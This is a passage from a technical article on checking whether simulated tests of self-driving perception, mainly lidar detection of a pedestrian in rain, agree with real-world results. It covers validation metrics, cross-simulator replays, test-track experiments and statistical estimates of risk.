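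The score also has two weaknesses. It weights every metre of distance equally, so errors at close range have little effect. The version with only the dense band put too few points on the pedestrian at short distances, yet it scored almost the same as the custom version. The method also leaves out every distance at which the real lidar recorded no points. A model that still places points on the pedestrian at those distances is not penalised, even though this is the error that leads to false confidence. Degenstein and colleagues present the score as an early check for gross mismatches, and it works for that purpose.

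Degenstein and colleagues contrast their method with *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, a study by the self-driving company Waabi that used paired real and simulated scenarios. They say the study analysed how errors in simulated lidar affect object detection, the prediction of other vehicles' movements and the planning of the car's own path. Several effects contributed to the difference between real and simulated lidar, and none explained it alone: the exact beam angles, the shapes of other vehicles, the car's movement during a sweep, missing points, surface materials, false points and multiple echoes. A sensor model that produces the right number of points can therefore still be wrong in other ways.

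### Separating bias from scatter

Real sensor data vary from one measurement to the next, so engineers usually compare distributions. A cumulative distribution F(x) gives the share of measurements that are at or below x. The area validation metric is the area between the real and the simulated curve:

area = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_real(x)| dx

If both sets of measurements contain the same number of values, engineers can sort each set, pair the values in order, and average the absolute differences. The result has the same unit as the measurements.

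The area doesn't show whether the simulated values are too high, too low or too widely spread. The double validation metric, which Rosenberger introduced in his dissertation, therefore gives two numbers, the bias and the scatter error. The bias is the area where the simulated values are too high minus the area where they are too low, which equals the difference between the averages. The scatter error is the area that remains after shifting the simulated curve by the bias.

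For example, a lidar might measure a target about 77.1 m away four times. Three models simulate the same measurements.

| | Measured distances (m) | Area | Bias | Scatter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lidar | 77.07, 77.09, 77.11, 77.13 | | | |
| Model A | 77.10, 77.12, 77.14, 77.16 | 3 cm | +3 cm | 0 cm |
| Model B | 77.03, 77.07, 77.13, 77.17 | 3 cm | 0 cm | 3 cm |
| Model C | 77.06, 77.10, 77.16, 77.20 | 3.5 cm | +3 cm | 3 cm |

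Models A and B have the same area but need different corrections. Subtracting 3 cm from every distance makes model A perfect, whereas model B needs less noise. Model C has both faults, but its area is only slightly larger.

For echo strength, scatter can matter as much as bias. Suppose the pedestrian's echo is on average 10% above the detection threshold, with a standard deviation of 10% of the threshold. The real lidar then detects the pedestrian in 84% of sweeps. A model with the correct average but half the standard deviation detects the pedestrian in 98%, so it produces runs of missed sweeps far too rarely. Even if the model matches the real distribution perfectly, its runs of misses may still be unrealistic, because a cumulative distribution doesn't record the order of the measurements.

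Other common measures miss other kinds of error. *Multi-level and Metrics Evaluation Approach for Data-Driven Based Sensor Models* (Li, Bamminger et al., 2024) uses the area metric alongside several of them. One is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the two sets of values no longer overlap, so it can't then distinguish an error of 10 cm from one of 10 m. Another is the correlation coefficient, which stays at 1 if every simulated distance is exactly 3 m too long.

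### One lidar beam in a corridor

The Darmstadt team applied the double validation metric to a model of a 32-channel lidar. It placed a square target that was 1 m wide and reflected 80% of the light at ten distances in a 95 m corridor. It measured indoors and at night to keep out other influences. Three lidars of the same type each recorded 2,000 frames at every distance. The team used half of the first lidar's frames to calibrate the model and the other half to test it. It analysed only the beam closest to the centre.

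The team used the two other lidars to set the tolerance, reasoning that a simulation of one lidar may differ from it by as much as another lidar of the same type does. The rangefinder's error could reach 6 mm at the longest distance, so the team resimulated each distance at the measured value and at the upper and lower ends of its uncertainty.

This produced 180 comparisons of distance, beam direction and the noise in each. The simulation passed all of them for beam direction and for both kinds of noise, but failed most of the 30 for systematic distance errors. At two positions, its errors differed by no more than 0.26 mm, while the permitted range was about 9 mm wide at one and 4 mm wide at the other. The team concluded that two comparison lidars were too few to set a sensible limit. It replaced the limit with the manufacturer's stated accuracy of ±3 cm, and the simulation then passed every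 comparison.

The formula for the limits may have contributed to the failures. If both comparison lidars measure longer distances than the first one, the permitted error range starts at zero, and a simulation that measures even a fraction of a millimetre too short fails. Among three similar lidars, the first will have the longest or shortest readings two-thirds of the time, so the limits will often be one-sided in this way.

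Loosening a limit after a failed test weakens the result, and the new range is 7 to 15 times as wide as the two old ranges. But an error of 3 cm is harmless for detecting a pedestrian at 77.1 m. The team might have chosen such a limit before the test if it had started from what the system under test needs. *Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* recommends considering those needs in future work.

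A greater weakness is that the 180 comparisons cover so little. The model doesn't yet simulate echo strength, so it can't reproduce a lidar missing a dark or wet coat. The team presents the work as a demonstration of the method and says echo strength and missed detections could be added next.

### The same output for a different reason

A network can produce the same output for a real and a simulated image while relying on different parts of each. Suppose a steering network uses the lane markings in real images but the edge of the sky in simulated ones. Its steering angles for real and simulated images may match on every ordinary road. If a search program then fades the simulated markings to look for failures, the network will still steer correctly, and the engineers will wrongly conclude that it can steer correctly on real roads with worn markings.

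*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that compares the evidence a network relies on in real and simulated images. A program changes the pixels of an image as little as possible until the network's output shifts by a set amount. The pixels that had to change form a map of the decisive evidence. The program maps both the real image and the simulated one, reduces each map to a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and calculates the mean squared difference between them. A second version adds up the evidence by type of object, such as road, sky or pole, which helps engineers see what has changed.

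The team used 96 photographs from KITTI, the collection of recorded street scenes, and the matching views from Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of the same drives. Each of ten image generators then used the copy's maps of object types to produce a synthetic counterpart for every photograph. Three networks processed all the images: one estimated the steering angle, one marked the area where the car could drive, and one marked the lane lines. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 comparisons.

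If similar outputs implied similar evidence, the maps would differ less when the outputs agreed better, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The table shows the correlations for the 96 pairs and for 60 more pairs from two other drives.

| Network | Correlation, 96 pairs | Correlation, 60 further pairs | Cases that looked faithful but relied on different evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | −0.07 | 163 of 960 |
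| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | 116 of 960 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 147 of 960 |

The correlations are weak and differ in sign. For steering, better agreement in the output went with slightly larger differences in the evidence. Neither the similarity of the images nor that of the networks' internal features reliably predicted how closely the evidence matched.

The last column adds up to 426 cases, or 14.8% of the total, in which the synthetic image ranked high for its appearance and for the network's output but the decisive evidence had moved. The ranking rule would flag 13.5% of the cases even if evidence and apparent quality were unrelated, so the excess, though statistically significant, is fewer than 40 cases. "Faithful" is also relative here. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on lane lines averaged only 0.12, and the paper's example of a lane-line case that looked faithful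 scores 0.20. The steering and drivable-area examples are much more convincing, at 0.94 and 0.83.

Safaei and colleagues also tried to use the measure to improve the generators. They trained one generator only to reproduce the target images. They trained the other nine to also match the networks' outputs (three generators), the decisive evidence (three), or the evidence by object type (three). None of the nine preserved the evidence significantly better than the first generator. With 96 pairs, the test could have missed a small improvement, but the result contradicts the team's earlier study, in which a lighter form of calibration had helped.

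Three of the nine, all trained for the steering network, produced visibly broken images. Yet one of these three had the best agreement of all ten on both drivable area and lane lines, so an engineer who judged the generators by these outputs alone would have picked one of the worst.

Weak correlations could also mean that the measure is mostly noise, so the team tested it on a known case. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another copy to keep using the road. On 60 images, both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The patch-reading copy's evidence map concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and it differed from the original network's map 2.1 times as much as the road-reading copy's map did. The measure therefore detects a large change in what a steering network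 relies on. A similar test for the other two networks didn't work.

It is harder to say how much the evidence has moved. When the team computed the maps with a different method, the two sets of results ranked the drivable-area cases very similarly (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly agreed for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to screen scenes. A large difference is a reason to examine a scene by hand, but a small one resolves only one of several doubts about the simulation. Comparing all 96 pairs takes about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, so engineers could run the comparison on scenes found by a search if they can find or record real counterparts.

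### From tested conditions to untested ones

Engineers can resimulate only what they have recorded, mostly in ordinary conditions, whereas a search moves towards rare ones. Good agreement between a model and recordings in moderate rain is weak evidence that the model is accurate in heavy rain. In the pedestrian example, the modelled coat darkens steadily as the rain gets heavier, but real cloth might stop darkening once it is soaked, for example at 10 mm/h. A model with this limit gives the same results as the original in up to 10 mm/h of rain, so no recording from that range can show which is right. At 20 mm/h, the robustness value is −10.5 m without the limit, and the car would hit the pedestrian at 11 m/s. With the limit, the robustness value is −1.7 m and the impact speed is 4.5 m/s.

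Recording more scenes under the same conditions doesn't show whether the model is accurate under other conditions. If the simulation agrees with reality in all 30 recorded scenes, engineers can be 95% confident that it disagrees in less than about 10% of scenes, but only for scenes drawn from the same conditions. Rosenberger and colleagues favour using sensitivity analysis to choose test scenes, so that engineers use their limited track time where the model is most likely to fail. They admit that it seems questionable to use a model to design its own test, because the analysis can't identify effects that the model leaves out. For example, if the model doesn't simulate wetting, the analysis won't show that a wet coat should be tested.

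Rain facilities can produce some rare conditions on demand. Li, Bamminger and colleagues used an outdoor plant in Austria that produces rain of 10 to 100 mm/h over a strip of track 80 m long and 6 m wide. The strip is just long enough for a pedestrian at 77.1 m, and the plant would cover the rain rates above 10 mm/h at which the two coat models differ. The VIVID teams used an indoor facility in Germany and one in Japan that is about 18 m high and reproduces many properties of natural rain.

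The height matters because drops must fall some distance to reach their natural speed. If they reach only 80% of it, the air contains 25% more drops at the same rain rate, and the beam weakens 25% faster. An attenuation formula fitted to such a test would overestimate how much natural rain weakens the beam. To avoid this, Aust and colleagues measured the sizes of the artificial drops and simulated the facility itself, including the columns of water under each sprinkler. If the model reproduces the measurements there, engineers can replace its artificial drops with natural ones and keep the rest of the model.

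Component tests examine each part of the model separately. A laboratory can soak a coat and measure how much laser light it reflects, while a rain facility can measure attenuation with a target that stays dry. VIVID's partners measured how materials such as asphalt, wood and rubber reflect radar waves, and the German and Japanese values for rough materials agreed well. If the modelled reflectance of the coat and attenuation by the rain are each accurate, the range equation can combine them for a rain rate and a coat that nobody has recorded together. Testing the parts separately also prevents errors in one from hiding errors in another, which can happen when the whole model is fitted to a complete scene.

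VIVID first tests the parts of a sensor model in the laboratory, then the complete model on a proving ground and finally in traffic. Each stage begins only after the previous one succeeds. The later stages are necessary because the parts can influence each other. For example, rain may wash dirt off a sensor cover or turn it into a film of mud, and separate tests of rain and dirt would reveal neither effect. Tests of individual parts also can't show how a neural network reacts to the combined signal.

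For some conditions, engineers have neither a facility nor a reliable component test. The VIVID teams could not produce snow or fog on demand, so they started with road measurements from a test vehicle. In 2023 they were still studying tyre spray. Simulated failures and passes in heavy spray are therefore both predictions from a largely untested part of the model.

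## Checking simulated failures against the real world

Each failure a search finds is a prediction until someone checks that scene, or one close to it, with real equipment. The checks range from a one-minute rerun to a day on a test track. Engineers do the quick checks first to remove as many false alarms as they can before booking the track.

### From a rerun to the test track

In the pedestrian example, a search might report that the car fails to stop for the 30% coat in 16 mm/h of rain, with a robustness value of −5.6 m. Engineers first rerun the scene with new random numbers to rule out an unlucky run. If the failure returns, they change the scene slightly to see whether it persists. In this example it does, because the lidar detects the coat too late at every rain rate from 12 to 20 mm/h.

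Other failures disappear when the scene changes slightly. The thin pole that falls between the rays of a simple lidar model, for example, reappears if engineers move it 12 cm to one side. Such a narrow failure suggests a fault in the simulator, although neural networks can have narrow failures too. A failure that needs centimetre precision is also hard to reproduce in a physical test and rare on the road.

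Next, engineers can rerun the scene in a second simulator, preferably one with independently written sensor models, and look for similar situations in recorded drives. Missed pedestrians are hard to find in recordings because they don't appear in the recorded object list, but engineers can work backwards from later detections. If the car detected a pedestrian at 50 m, they can trace that person back through earlier sweeps and check whether the lidar recorded any points on that person at 77 m. This can confirm a late detection but not a collision, since the recorded car may have been driving more slowly and stopped in time.

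The failure in the example is a missing echo, so engineers can try to reproduce it with a parked car. They put the car in a rain facility, dress a dummy in the coat and move it away from the car until the lidar no longer detects it. The simulation predicts that this will happen at 71.5 m. If the lidar still detects the dummy at 77.1 m, the model is wrong about the coat or the rain.

Checking failures that depend on braking or steering requires a moving car. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track while a computer feeds it virtual pedestrians. This tests the real brakes without endangering anyone. But if the virtual pedestrians' lidar echoes come from the same lidar model as in the original simulation, the test can't confirm a lidar failure.

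### The same scenes in a second simulator

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of simulator matters by testing PeVi, a camera-based system that warns drivers of pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In every scene, a pedestrian crossed a straight road from the right. The team kept the scenery simple so that it would look alike in both simulators, then used NSGA-II to vary the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

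In each simulator, 40 searches produced 400 scenes, all collisions or near misses. The team counted a scene as a violation if PeVi had also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then replayed every scene in the other simulator.

| Found in | Replayed in | Violations that remained | Other scenes that became violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 38 of 171 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 of 164 |

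An engineer who kept only the PreScan failures that Pro-SiVIC reproduced would discard two thirds of them. Some loss is expected because each search picked the scenes that looked worst in its own simulator, but this doesn't explain why the loss was much larger in one direction. In 106 of the 151 violations that weren't reproduced, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, so the simulators must have moved them differently. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. Only a car speed of at least 20 m/s reliably led to violations in both simulators. Borg and colleagues had no real car to compare with, so they couldn't tell which simulator was more realistic.

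Later work combines simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) presents "digital siblings", in which a lane-keeping network drives the same roads in two simulators and failures that occur in both take priority. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but the failures being predicted came from a third simulation, a digital copy of a small-scale vehicle. Another method, MultiSim, searches for failures across several simulators. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that the reported benefits don't establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with reality.

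Agreement between simulators is stronger evidence of a real failure when their errors are independent. Suppose each of two simulators reports a failure in 10% of the scenes that a real car would pass. Both do so in only 1% of these scenes if their errors are independent, but in up to 10% if both leave out the same effect. Requiring agreement also discards real failures. If each simulator independently reproduces 80% of them, both reproduce only 64%. A failure that appears in only one simulator should therefore stay on the list for track testing, but at a lower priority.

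### A hesitant pedestrian on the track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a real car to check the results of a simulated search in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The car, a 2018 Lincoln MKZ with a lidar and three cameras, ran Apollo 3.5, from January 2019. In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road and walked on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

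The team ran 1,294 scenes in the LGSVL simulator, using a detailed copy of a test site in California. A scene failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, and about 2% of the scenes failed. To test on the real track, the team chose two failures, three passes that lay close to failures, and two passes surrounded by other passes. They drove these seven scenes 23 times, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

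On the track, five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car inched forward and hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of simulated passes, 14 were safe. The unsafe run was of a scene in which the simulated car had stayed 5.85 m away. The real car came within 1.94 m in that run, but stayed 5.73 m and 6.36 m away in the other two runs of the same scene.

Results varied widely between runs. In one scene, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. One reason is that someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so the track scene never quite matched the simulated one. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues measured what had happened in several runs and simulated each one five more times. The real and simulated paths still differed more than the repeated simulations differed from one another. The simulated car also turned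 more sharply, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

A single safe run on the track therefore doesn't refute a simulated failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, engineers need five runs if the scene fails half the time and 29 if it fails one time in ten. In this experiment, eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on about 25 runs.

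The cause of the collision also has to match, because a track test can reproduce a simulated collision without confirming the perception failure that caused it in the simulator. When the team replayed the recorded data, they traced only one of the six unsafe runs to perception. In that run, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. The team attributed another run to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and the other four to the planner, which switched between yielding and overtaking.

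### Why simulated passes need checking too

The 23 runs fit into a two-by-two table.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Passed in simulation | 1 | 14 |

The first row shows the rate of false alarms, three in eight runs, and the second shows the rate of false confidence, one in 15. If the team had staged only simulated failures, the second row would be empty no matter how many they staged.

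A small error rate among passes can matter more than a large one among failures, because there are far more passes. The search produced about 26 failing scenes and 1,268 passing ones. If the rates from the track applied to all of them, about 16 of the failures (5/8 of 26) and 85 of the passes (1/15 of 1,268) would be unsafe in reality. The simulation would have missed 85 of the 101 unsafe scenes, even though 93% of its passes were correct.

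That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because 10 of the 15 runs came from passes chosen for being close to failures. The five runs of the other passes were all safe, but even if they were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of an unsafe run is below 45%.

A better estimate requires a random sample of the scenes that passed in simulation. If engineers run 300 randomly chosen scenes in the real world and no run is unsafe, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs are unsafe. At 25 runs a day, this takes 12 days. They can save time by testing narrow passes more often than wide ones and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling. They must still test some wide passes, because a scene can pass by a wide margin when the sensor model leaves out an effect such as water on the sensor's cover.

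### Many more pairs with a very small car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, could make more comparisons because they used a 1:16 scale car. It drove laps of an 11 m track at up to 1.4 m/s, while a simulated copy drove the same track in a game engine. Three neural networks steered from camera images. During each lap, a program altered the images in one of 19 ways, such as blur, artificial fog or a change in brightness, at one of five strengths. The combinations gave 285 pairs of laps.

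The number of failures was similar in simulation (197) and on the real track (206), but the real car left the track without recovering in 191 laps, compared with 152 for the simulated car. Some laps also had different outcomes in simulation and on the real track. When the program changed the contrast, brightness or colour saturation, the simulated car failed in 27 of 45 laps and the real one in 38. At least 11 of the 18 simulated passes in this group therefore gave false confidence, because the real car failed in the same laps.

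Adversarial image patterns, by contrast, caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 real laps, so at least ten of the simulated failures were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural noise in real images makes such attacks less effective.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The team trained separate copies of each network on simulated and real images, so some of the differences may come from training. They also used software to add the fog to both sets of images, so the experiment can't show how well a simulator reproduces real fog.

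To reduce track testing, Stocco and colleagues propose that when a test passes in simulation, engineers repeat it on the real car only if the network's uncertainty in simulation was above the median. They report that this halves the number of physical tests. A cut at the median would remove about half the tests even if uncertainty did not predict real failures, so the method's value depends on how many real failures are in the half that engineers skip.

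### What 235 studies measured

Few of the many studies on the reality gap make full pass-or-fail comparisons. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature since 2018 and classified 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap for automated driving. Of these, 132 compare simulation with reality directly, but they mostly compare intermediate quantities. Across all 235 studies, 107 report measures of sensor data or perception, 96 of driving behaviour and 37 of vehicle dynamics, while only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions.

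Only 61 studies report measures from more than one of these four families. Of those, nine report at least three families and three report all four. A study that reports only one family can't trace an error from the sensor data through the car's behaviour to the verdict. A study that reports several may not trace one either, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell from their data how many did.

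The evidence is thinnest for rain, fog and spray, which produce many perception corner cases. Full-size vehicles appear in 76 of the studies, but only three used a chamber or similar facility to create these conditions artificially. Researchers also have little to reuse, because 188 studies report no public code, data or other test material. The survey leaves out unpublished industrial work, so manufacturers may know more than the published studies show.

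Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four cells of the two-by-two table. They also want ordinary scenes kept separate from scenes near the pass-or-fail boundary, where small errors are most likely to change the result.

### What simulated tests can say about risk

Even a complete table describes only the scenes that engineers chose. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, ask what such tests can establish about risk on the road. Their measure is the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. If engineers divide driving into types of scenario, this probability is

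θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ

where θᵢ is the chance of failure in type i and Opᵢ is that type's share of real driving. A search for the worst scenes estimates neither. Finding 200 failures with pedestrians in heavy rain, for instance, doesn't show how often a car meets such pedestrians, or what share of those meetings end badly.

Engineers who use simulated runs to estimate failure rates also have to show that the simulator's rate is about the same as the rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a test they call risk estimation fidelity, which requires the two estimated rates to differ by less than a tolerance ε, with a confidence of at least 1 − α. Their example sets a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a confidence of 95%, and counts near misses as failures.

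1. In 500 scenarios on the road, the car has 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 simulated scenarios it has 45, or 2.25%.
2. The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.88. The calculated confidence that it is within the tolerance is 83%, so the simulator fails the test.
3. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence only to 91%.
4. The engineers improve the simulator. It now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and just passes.
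5. They run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and obtain a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

Most of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the 500 road scenarios, so even unlimited simulation would reduce the standard error only from 0.88 to 0.81. The narrow interval at the end applies only to the simulated rate. Adding the permitted difference of 2 points on each side widens it to about 0.7% to 5%.

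The test is least useful for rare failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If the car fails in one scenario out of 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 road scenarios will contain no failure, and a simulator that can't produce the failure will then match the road results perfectly. The simulated and real failure rates can also be equal when the failures themselves are entirely different. Claims about rare failures therefore also need other evidence, such as the quality of the physical models and of their development. Zhao and colleagues want to use Bayesian methods to combine this evidence with test results, but leave that to future work. They also suggest a stricter limit for missed hazards than for false alarms.

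### What follows from a confirmed failure

The number of confirmed failures is a poor measure of how much fixing them will improve the car's safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fault that causes a failure every five years contributes as much to the failure rate as 1,000 of these rare faults. Engineers should therefore rank confirmed cases by how often the conditions occur and how severe the result is.

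The right fix depends on whether the lidar or the network missed the pedestrian. If the lidar recorded enough points but the network failed to detect the pedestrian, engineers can retrain the network on similar scenes. Beyond 71.5 m, the echo from the 30% coat in 16 mm/h of rain is too weak to register, so retraining won't help, but a stronger laser or a more sensitive receiver could.

The developer can also narrow the operational design domain by limiting the car's speed. If the lidar detects the pedestrian at 71.5 m, a car travelling at up to 23.9 m/s can stop in time, though without any margin. In 20 mm/h of rain the limit is 22.9 m/s, so a small reduction from 25 m/s is enough for this coat. The lidar detects the 5% coat only at about 30 m in such rain, so the limit falls to about 14 m/s (50 km/h). Such speed limits work only if the car can measure how hard it is raining. The Tesla degradation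 detector that NHTSA is investigating has a similar task.

Engineers should test a fix on scenes that played no part in it. A network retrained on the failing scene may pass that scene because it has memorised the details. Before retraining, they should set aside variants of the scene with different coats, postures, backgrounds and rain rates. After retraining, they should also repeat scenes that the old version passed, since retraining can damage abilities the network already had, and run the search again to find where the new version is weakest.

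A fix can also invalidate earlier evidence about the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend working out which comparisons with reality still apply after a change, instead of repeating all of them or none. For example, a more sensitive lidar will register raindrop echoes that used to fall below its threshold. The old comparisons did not cover the model's accuracy for those echoes, so engineers have to test the new sensor in the rain facility before they rely on the tests it passes in simulation.
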